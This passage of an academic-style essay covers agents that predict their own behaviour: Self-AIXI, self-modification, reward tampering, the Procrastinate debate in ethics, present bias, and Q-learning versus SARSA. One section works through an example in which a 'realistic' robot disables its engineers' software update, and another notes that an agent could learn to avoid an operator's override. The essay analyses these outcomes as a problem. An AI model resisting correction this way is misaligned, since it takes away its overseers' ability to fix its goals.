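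If the clumsy policy starts with a weight of 20%, entering is worth only 5.3, and the robot takes the corridor. If both policies act alike in the hall, trips through the corridor give no evidence about which one the robot has, so the weights never change and the robot keeps avoiding the workshop because of a mistake it would never make.

### Is a choice evidence about the chooser?

The result also depends on whether the robot treats its present choice as evidence about which policy it follows. Suppose the careful policy enters the workshop 90% of the time and the clumsy one 10% of the time. A robot that updates on the act of entering lowers the probability it assigns to the clumsy policy from 20% to under 3%, so it values entering at about 7.6 and goes in. A robot that doesn't update until later still values entering at 5.3.

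The two robots follow different theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers what its action would reveal, while under causal decision theory it considers only what the action would cause. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found that one equation in the Self-AIXI paper leaves out the update on the latest action, which would make Self-AIXI a causal reasoner for one step. They think this was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. The formula above includes the update.

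### When does Self-AIXI match AIXI?

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall compared with AIXI shrinks to zero under three conditions:

- The true environment is among those the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy is among those it considers.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition on the situations that its own behavior doesn't lead to.

The first part of the proof shows that ζ learns to predict Self-AIXI's actions. Because Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest value, that value eventually barely exceeds the average value under ζ's predictions. The agent can therefore gain almost nothing by changing one action and then acting as ζ predicts.

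If no single change would help in any situation at all, the policy is optimal. But Self-AIXI has learned this only for the situations it actually reaches. The third condition fills the gap. Call the optimal value minus the value the agent forecasts for itself its shortfall. Then, on average:

```
shortfall after the worst next action  ≤  (1 + α) · shortfall after the agent's own next action,   with 1 + α < 1/γ
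```

This α is a small number from the proof, unrelated to the step size. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after any other action must be less than about 1.11 times the shortfall on the agent's own path. If a single change can also gain at most β, the total shortfall is less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). For example, with the same γ, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the shortfall is less than about 0.18 on a scale where values run from 0 to 1.

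Catt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. The proof of their main theorem depends on the condition, although it does not appear in the theorem's statement.

The theorem also evaluates both agents using Self-AIXI's beliefs about the environment. To show that the two earn equal reward in the true environment, Catt and colleagues also assume that Self-AIXI learns to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over. Even matching AIXI doesn't guarantee optimal behavior, because AIXI itself doesn't learn to act optimally in every environment.

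They also tested rough approximations of both agents that a computer can run. The one based on Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two. This suggests that self-prediction can be useful in practice, but it provides little evidence about the limit that the theorem describes.

### Putting the agent on its own list

The second condition is hard to meet. If Self-AIXI's policy is missing from the list of possible policies, adding it changes the forecast ζ and therefore the action values. This may change the policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the list. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable list exists but did not construct one.

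If a program asks a predictor whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite, any definite answer is wrong. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A typical question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. For the contrary program and a threshold of one half, the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

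A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such oracles exist. Some are limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, although it can never tell how close it is.

Wyeth and colleagues let Self-AIXI consider every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. They prove that Self-AIXI's own policy is then one of these policies, if it can randomize between equally good actions. They leave aside the third condition, which they call "technical and slightly unnatural." They say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

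### A forecast that keeps the agent from improving

The conjecture is false in general. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, even when its own policy is on its list.

In the simplest version of their example, the agent chooses between "up" and "down" at every step. "Up" pays a reward R as long as the agent has never played "down", and nothing afterwards. The first "down" pays nothing, but each further "down" in an unbroken streak pays 1. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.85, an agent that has only ever played "up" faces these discounted totals:

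| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Up forever | 8.5 |
| Down forever | 9 |
| Down once, then up forever | 0 |

Once AIXI has learned the rules, it compares the first two plans and plays "down". If Self-AIXI starts out almost certain that it will always play "up", even after trying "down", it compares the first plan with the third and plays "up". This confirms its forecast, so it keeps playing "up" and in the long run earns 0.85 per step when it could earn 1.

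The agent correctly forecasts every step it takes, but it would be wrong about what happens after a "down". If something forced it to play "down" once, a second "down" would give an immediate reward of 1 and "up" would give nothing, so the agent would choose "down" again. It never finds this out because it never plays "down". Meulemans and colleagues say the agent fails because it does not "trust its future self".

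The third condition fails. While the agent keeps playing "up", its shortfall is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. After one "down", the best possible total is 10 but the agent forecasts roughly 0 for itself, so the shortfall is about 10. This is about 20 times as large, and the proof allows a factor of at most 1.11.

Looking a few steps further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes over its next k actions and predicts the rest. They make the first k "down" actions give no reward and choose R between γ^(k+1) and γ^k. With k = 10 and γ = 0.9, R could be 0.33. "Up" forever then has a discounted value of 3.3 and "down" forever about 3.5, so the loss is smaller than before. But the agent gets 0.33 per step forever when it could eventually get 1.

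The proof relies on an unfavorable choice of starting weights. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Meulemans and colleagues construct a language in which programs that always play "up" are very short. For any other program, the language has a shorter variant that returns to "up" after a streak of k "down" actions. The theorem therefore shows that Self-AIXI can get stuck, but not that it usually would. However, the delivery robot got stuck in a similar way just by assigning a 20% probability to being clumsy.

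Occasional forced exploration would help the robot. After it is forced into the workshop once and drives forward there, the clumsy policy's weight falls from 20% to 11%. Entering is then worth 6.5, so the robot goes back by choice. Self-AIXI has no forced exploration, whereas the convergence proofs for Q-learning require the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

The counterexample also affects work that assumes convergence. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that Self-AIXI comes to seek "empowerment", meaning situations in which it has a lot of control over what happens next. Their argument relies partly on Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions approaching the optimal policy over time, which does not happen when Self-AIXI gets stuck.

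### Learning a self-forecast without relying on it

An agent can learn to predict itself without using the prediction to plan. Meulemans and colleagues mainly study agents with one set of beliefs about whole "universes", each of which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such an agent can treat its own choices as evidence about other agents that resemble it. The version with full planning learns to forecast its own actions accurately, but it ignores the forecast when choosing and instead searches for the best action at every later step, as AIXI does. The versions that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead rely on the forecast, and a similar counterexample applies to them.

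The problem of including the agent among the programs it considers also arises here. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a planner called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together. If it considers only the kinds of programs that AIXI does, its own behavior is not among them, and it never learns to predict some sequences of actions and percepts.

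### Forecasting a change to oneself

AIXI's formula has no term for a change to the agent itself. It treats actions as affecting only percepts, and it assumes that the same planner will choose every later action to maximize the same goal. If AIXI drank the whisky from the earlier gridworld, it would still plan as if it were sober.

Self-AIXI could in principle do better, because a policy on its list can depend on the whole history. One such policy might act sensibly until the agent drinks from the flask and randomly afterwards. If Self-AIXI gave that policy enough weight, it would avoid drinking. For the same reason, it could learn to avoid an operator's override if its history recorded the executed actions.

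*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt and colleagues, defines these possibilities for an agent whose actions can rewrite its own program. In the formulas below, u_now is the agent's present utility function, which scores outcomes as rewards do. π is its present policy, and π_next is the policy that will actually be in control after the action a. E averages over what may happen.

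```
ignorant   Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · Q(h′, π(h′)) ]
realistic  Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · Q(h′, π_next(h′)) ]
```

Both agents judge the future by what they want now, but they differ in which policy they assume will choose their later actions. The ignorant agent calculates values as if its current policy will stay in control, however it modifies itself. The realistic agent uses whichever policy its action leaves in control. "Ignorant" refers to the calculation rather than the agent's knowledge, since an agent can know that its program may change and still use the ignorant formula.

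A change to the utility function affects only what later versions of the agent will try to achieve, so it counts as a change to the policy in both formulas.

The paper also defines a hedonistic agent, which judges each outcome by the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs. This agent has a reason to give itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

A robot that expects a software update shows how the three differ. Suppose the robot delivers one parcel a day, and its current utility function gives 1 for a parcel and nothing for sorting boxes. Tonight its engineers will install a new function that gives 3 for a day of sorting and still gives 1 for a parcel. The robot can deliver today's parcel and let the update happen, or spend today disabling updates and deliver parcels from tomorrow on. Let γ = 0.9.

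| Agent | Deliver, then get the update | Disable updates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Deliver |
| Realistic | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Disable updates |
| Hedonistic | 1 + 27 = 28 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Deliver |

The ignorant robot expects to keep delivering parcels after the update. The realistic robot correctly expects to sort boxes, which it doesn't currently value. The hedonistic robot also expects to sort boxes, and it values the higher scores it will get.

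An agent using the realistic formula also won't swap its policy for one that does worse by its present utility function. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two policies, so it might make the swap by accident or for a tiny gain. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a related result, that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its present way of valuing the future. The paper notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It also cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI agents will try to protect their utility functions from modification.

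### Considering or ignoring a new reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction to agents whose reward function may change during their lifetime, for example because their designers want to correct it. The paper starts with agents that judge the future by their current reward function. Like the ignorant and realistic agents, these have no reason to install an easier reward function for its own sake.

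If an agent's reward function changes, its current and later selves may have different goals, a problem known as time inconsistency. An agent that accounts for this expects its later self to pursue the new rewards, so, like the realistic robot, it has a reason to prevent the change. That helps if an attacker is trying to corrupt the reward function, but it is a serious problem if the designers are trying to fix a mistake. An agent that ignores the inconsistency plans as if its later self will pursue the current rewards, so it has no such reason to resist or encourage the change. It resembles Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents, which act as if they will never be interrupted again.

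An agent that ignores the change can waste effort. Suppose the parcel robot can spend half of today loading a van, which lowers today's reward by 0.5 and lets it deliver one more parcel tomorrow. If it ignores tonight's update, it values the extra parcel at 0.9 and loads the van. Tomorrow it sorts boxes instead and doesn't use the van. A robot that considered the update would not load the van, but it would also disable the update if it could.

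## Should a planner count on its best future conduct or its likely conduct?

The parcel robot's later self had different goals because engineers had changed them. People run into a similar conflict without outside interference when they agree to a task and then keep putting it off. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone who expects to fall short should plan for it, while economists have worked out how such people behave and how much worse off it leaves them.

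### Professor Procrastinate

A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it, because the book would then go unreviewed. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer. He could write the review if he accepted, but he will keep putting it off. Should he accept?

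Holly Smith published the original version of this case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). To give it numbers, suppose a written review is worth 10, a broken promise −10 and a refusal 2. If he would write with probability p after accepting, then:

```
value of accepting = 10 · p − 10 · (1 − p) = 20p − 10
```

This is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. If he writes half the reviews he promises, accepting is worth 0 on a realistic forecast, so he should decline. On an idealized forecast, accepting is worth 10 whatever p is. As at the fork, the two forecasts give different values for an option that is very good if he follows through and very bad if he doesn't.

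In the usual version of the story, p is 0. Philosophers in this debate generally assume there is a definite fact about what a person would freely do in any situation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the debate doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Possibilism and actualism

According to possibilism, you ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to you over the rest of your life. Procrastinate's best course is to accept and write, which he can do, so he ought to accept. According to actualism, you ought to do whatever would actually turn out best if you did it. Procrastinate wouldn't write if he accepted, so he ought to decline.

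Both sides agree that he could write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about whether "accept and write" should count as an option when he decides how to reply to the editor.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept however bad the result, even if his broken promise would end a student's career. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but that given that he won't write, he ought to decline.

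A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should surely tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answered that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say and needs to turn right to save hundreds of lives, you should tell the child to turn left.

The objection may be harder to answer when only the planner's own interests are at stake. In Christopher Woodard's example, Smith is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and take the flight, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board. It is hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy it. Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats moral and practical cases alike, because in both it considers what a person can control, and Smith can control whether she boards.

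Actualism faces the opposite objection, that it excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more reliable colleague would have, merely because he is unreliable. Worse, actualism can imply that someone should do something terrible. Suppose a murderer would kill ten people tomorrow if he killed nobody today, but would kill nobody tomorrow if he killed one person today. He could easily refrain from killing on both days, yet actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

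Actualists reply that ignoring what a person will do has worse consequences. Accepting is part of both the best and the worst courses of action open to Procrastinate, and if he accepted, he would take the worst.

Jackson and Pargetter also give a more conciliatory answer, in which what Procrastinate ought to do depends on the choices being compared. Between saying yes and saying no, he ought to say no. Among complete courses of action, he ought to say yes and then write. He can't follow both verdicts, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after saying yes, so the obligation to say no would disappear. This answer requires giving up a principle that many philosophers want to keep, that if you ought to do two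 things together, you ought to do each of them. Critics also complain that he can't work out from the theory which "ought" to act on when he answers the editor.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. In a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy can either play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and either way he can give to charity tomorrow. Both courses of action, including the gift, would be equally good, so possibilism permits him to do either tonight. But he will give tomorrow only if he reads Singer tonight, so actualism requires him to read and thereby do something about his apathy.

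### What can he settle now?

According to securitism, a view between these two, what a person should do depends on what they can make sure of at the moment of choice. In one version of the story, Procrastinate would accept while already intending not to write, but he would write if he accepted with a firm intention to do so. On this view, he should accept. If he would instead fail to write whatever he resolved today, he should decline.

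The difference is whether the failure is still under his control when he replies. Douglas Portmore's version also requires that the attitudes that would secure the good result be acceptable. So if the only way to ensure that you eat a healthy dinner tonight is to believe, irrationally, that your life depends on it, you are not obligated this afternoon to eat one.

Securitism still excuses the second professor because his character is worse, and critics such as Timmerman object to this. What it requires can also change over time. Jacob Ross imagines a good woman whose kidnappers will corrupt her. The best she can now make sure of is that she kills one person in five years, although when that day comes she will be able to kill nobody. Securitism now implies that she ought to kill one person then, but on the day it will imply that she ought not to. Defenders reply that nothing she does today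 can secure the better result, and that we should treat such later acts like other people's acts, as facts to plan around.

Other philosophers keep both answers. Michael McKinsey ranks a person's obligations, so Procrastinate's primary obligation is to accept and write, and his secondary obligation is to decline. Hybridism, which Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend, separates a moral "ought" from a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In the practical sense, people sometimes ought to do something wrong now to keep themselves from doing something worse later.

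These views mostly assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people whose future free choices are still open. If there are only probabilities of what he would do, a calculation like the one that gives the 0.6 threshold is a natural way to decide.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

A common reason plans fail is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose April 1, but when that day arrives, most people would rather wait.

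A simple model adds to the discount factor γ a second number, β, between 0 and 1, which multiplies everything that isn't happening now:

```
value today = u₀ + β · ( γ · u₁ + γ² · u₂ + γ³ · u₃ + … )
```

Here u₀ is the reward or penalty felt today, u₁ the one felt tomorrow, and so on. This β is unrelated to the softmax parameter in the section on chattering. If β is 1, people stick to their plans unless they learn something new, but if it is below 1, they can reverse a plan just because its date has arrived.

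Such a person's choices depend on what they expect their later selves to do. Robert Strotz described two possibilities in the mid-1950s. A naive planner thinks that later selves will share today's preferences and carry out today's plan. A sophisticated planner knows that they won't, and chooses the best action given what those selves will actually do. Unlike naive planners, who see no need for it, sophisticated planners may also pay to limit their own choices, for example by joining a savings club that locks their money away until Christmas.

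Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes applies the distinction to a person who most wants to try a drug and then stop, but will prefer to continue after trying it. The naive planner tries the drug and becomes addicted, while the sophisticated one never tries it.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued for a resolute planner, who adopts the best plan and then follows it because it was the plan, even when something else looks more attractive. For the professor's invitation, the results are:

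| Planner | Reply | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts | Never writes | −10 |
| Sophisticated | Declines | Someone else reviews the book | 2 |
| Resolute | Accepts | Writes | 10 |

The obvious objection to resolute choice is that if everything the professor cares about on the day favors putting off the review, it is unclear why his earlier decision should matter. A defender can answer that people who can follow through on their plans do better than those who can't, and don't have to pay for a savings club. Both may be right, since only people who really are resolute get this advantage. A professor who wrongly thinks he is resolute is naive, but if he really is resolute, his forecast of his best conduct is also realistic because he will act on it.

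### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that an accurate self-forecast can make things worse as well as better. In their main example, a cinema shows four films on consecutive Saturdays, starting this week: a mediocre one, a good one, a great one and the best one, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each planner has β = 0.5 and no other discounting.

In the first version, the planner must spend one of the four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. In the second, the planner has one ticket and must choose which film to see.

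| Planner | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) |
| Naive | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (week 2) | 3 (week 1) |

The naive planner puts off the report every week. On the first Saturday, missing a film worth 3 today feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. The planner makes the same choice on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated planner knows that if the report is still unwritten in week 3, it will wait until week 4. In week 2, this planner therefore compares losing 5 now with losing 13 in week 4, which counts as 6.5, and writes the report.

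With the ticket, the same foresight hurts the planner. In week 3, the great film is worth 8 now and the best film, a week away, counts as only 6.5, so the planner would see the great film. Knowing this in week 2, the planner would compare 5 now with 8 next week, which counts as 4, and would give in then too. In week 1, it therefore compares 3 with 2.5 and sees the worst film. The naive planner, who wrongly expects to hold out for the best film, waits until week 3 and sees the great film.

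These losses can become large even if the bias is small. Suppose β = 0.9 and a job must be finished within 25 weeks, with an unpleasantness that starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week. Waiting one more week always looks slightly better to the naive planner, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so it does the job in the last week, when the unpleasantness is 9.8. The sophisticated planner does the job in the first week. If the job is instead a treat whose value grows at the same rate, the sophisticated planner does worse. It expects to give in near the end, so it also gives in the week before that, and so on back to the first week, when it takes the treat and gets 1. The naive planner holds out until week 24 and gets 9.0.

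O'Donoghue and Rabin prove the general result for an activity that a person must do exactly once. A tiny present bias can cause severe losses only for naive people when the cost comes before the reward, and only for sophisticated people when the reward comes first.

The rule can change when the planner must act more than once. Suppose treats are worth 6, 11 and 21 on three successive days, β is 0.5, and the planner must take exactly two. The naive planner takes the first, expecting to wait for the third, but then takes the second instead, for a total of 17. The sophisticated planner skips the first day, so it must take the other two, for a total of 32. Like the savings club, skipping the first day removes a later temptation.

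Foresight can also make people overcorrect. In another example, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday is the best choice, and a student without present bias would wait until then. A sophisticated student knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write a worse one on Friday.

### How well do people foresee their own choices?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. They chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how many tasks they would choose when the work was immediate, and the experimenters compared these predictions with their actual choices.

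People chose 10–12% fewer tasks when they had to do them right away than when they could do them on any later date. The estimated present-bias parameter β was 0.83, where 1 means no bias. Participants foresaw at most 24% of this bias, and a person who foresees 24% of it expects to act as if β were about 0.96. By this measure, people are much closer to the naive planner than to the sophisticated one.

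Participants also wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when they chose just after finishing some work than just before it. Augenblick and Rabin call this projection bias, because people seem to project their present tiredness onto a later day.

*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter experiment in which participants showed more self-knowledge. The final analysis covered 80 people recruited online, who chose and predicted their work over three days. They allotted about 14% fewer tasks to the same day than to a later one, and had predicted a difference of about 10%. Estimates of β for effort were 0.70–0.79, while participants' predictions implied a β of 0.80–0.88, so they foresaw roughly 60% of their bias. This result is not firmly established, because the sample was small and the gap between actual and predicted bias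 was not statistically significant.

Augenblick and Rabin paid people after all the work was over, so they had to assume that people are as impatient for money as they are to avoid work. Cerrone and colleagues paid everyone on the third day, which let them estimate present bias for money and for work separately, and they found no significant present bias for money on average. When they applied Augenblick and Rabin's assumption to their own data, participants looked more self-aware, so the assumption probably doesn't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little self-awareness.

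Cerrone and colleagues also report that in Fedyk's 2024 version of the experiment, people predicted other people's present bias better than their own. If this holds for reviewers too, the friend advising Procrastinate is likely to have a better estimate of p than he does. An error in his estimate changes his decision only if the estimate and the true p are on opposite sides of 0.6. A professor who thinks he writes 80% of his reviews but actually writes 50% will accept for an expected 6 and get an average of 0. One who thinks he writes 95% but writes 75% is also too optimistic, but he is right to accept.

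### The professor as a learning agent

Suppose a learning agent faces Procrastinate's choice, with a reward of 10 for accepting and writing, −10 for accepting and not writing, and 2 for declining, and no discounting. Q-learning estimates the value of accepting as if the agent will go on to write, while SARSA estimates it from how often the agent actually writes after accepting.

| Assumed later conduct | Ethics | Economics | Algorithm | Value of accepting |
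|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible | Possibilism | Naive planner | Q-learning | 10 |
| The likely conduct | Actualism | Sophisticated planner | SARSA | 20p − 10 |

If p is 0.5, every entry in the first row supports accepting the editor's request, and every entry in the second supports declining it, though the reasons can differ within a row.

A possibilist can know that Procrastinate won't write the review, because possibilism is a view about what he ought to do, and the forecast is irrelevant to that. The naive planner makes a forecast, but it is wrong. Q-learning resembles the possibilist in one respect, because no number of missed reviews would change its estimate for accepting. But once exploration stops, a Q-learning agent with correct values behaves like the resolute planner, so accepting really is worth 10.

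### Random slips and failures of will

Exploration is a poor model of procrastination. An ε-greedy agent with two actions writes the review with probability p = 1 − ε/2, which falls below 0.6 only if ε is above 0.8. With ε = 0.1, SARSA estimates the value of accepting as 9, so in the professor's place the agent would accept, and it would write the review 19 times out of 20.

The designer sets how often the agent explores, and the agent's slips don't depend on how tempting the wrong action is. An exploring agent still estimates a higher value for writing even when it fails to write. A present-biased professor fails to write because putting it off looks better to him when he is at his desk. He would write if an editor offered a large enough immediate payment, whereas an agent that explores at a fixed rate would slip just as often.

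The learners in the earlier sections can't have a present bias because they use a single discount factor for every step, so two future rewards keep the same order as they approach. To build a learner that procrastinates, a designer would have to make it choose actions with the extra β and evaluate its plans without β. A naive learner would then predict that it will act on its long-run values, and a sophisticated one would predict that it will act on its biased values, as the economists describe.

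### Experience and reasoning about motives

The sophisticated planner in the film example can predict what would happen in week 3 without living through it, because it knows the films and the size of the bias and can work backward from the last Saturday. SARSA has to fall off the cliff to learn what its behavior leads to, so it is more like a person who has noticed that they never finish reviews but hasn't asked why.

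This makes SARSA slow to correct its estimates after its behavior improves. Suppose years of unwritten reviews have lowered its estimate for accepting to −10, and it then changes so that it would write every review it accepted. The estimate rises only when exploration makes it accept, as with the short route at the fork after an early jump. With a step size of 0.1, it needs nine such acceptances before it prefers to accept. Procrastinate, by contrast, could ask the editor for a strict deadline, think through how he himself would react to it, and accept the next invitation.

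Actualism doesn't depend on his record either, so he ought to accept today if the deadline would make him write. A SARSA agent acts on its past experience, which is good evidence about the future only while its conduct stays much the same.

On the other hand, past conduct affects SARSA's estimates more reliably than it affects people's. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that naive people reliably learn from experience. They describe the familiar experience of knowing that we tend to be too optimistic about finishing projects while still being too optimistic about the current one. SARSA can't treat the current project as an exception, because every missed review lowers the same estimate.

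### The present choice stays free

SARSA predicts the agent's conduct only after the present action, so it takes that later conduct as given but leaves the agent's reply to the editor open. Actualism treats the professor the same way.

A puzzle from Smith shows what goes wrong when someone also treats part of their present conduct as given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally, without speeding up. Since she is going to change lanes, it would be better to speed up, which would disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to speed up, it would be better to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she speeds up in her own lane and hits the truck.

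Smith's solution was to compare every complete combination of actions Jones can take at that moment. The best is to stay in her lane without speeding up. SARSA makes this comparison automatically if each of its actions specifies both the lane and the speed, because it then chooses the two together instead of predicting one and choosing the other to fit.

The agent has the same freedom at every later step. Suppose Procrastinate accepts against the actualist's advice. He can now choose whether to write, and because writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth −10, the actualist and the possibilist both tell him to write. A SARSA agent on the ledge also prefers to step rather than jump, and it jumps only when exploring. The professor has only his own wishes to overcome, so the possibilist can reasonably ask why he should treat a choice he will soon make as something outside his control.
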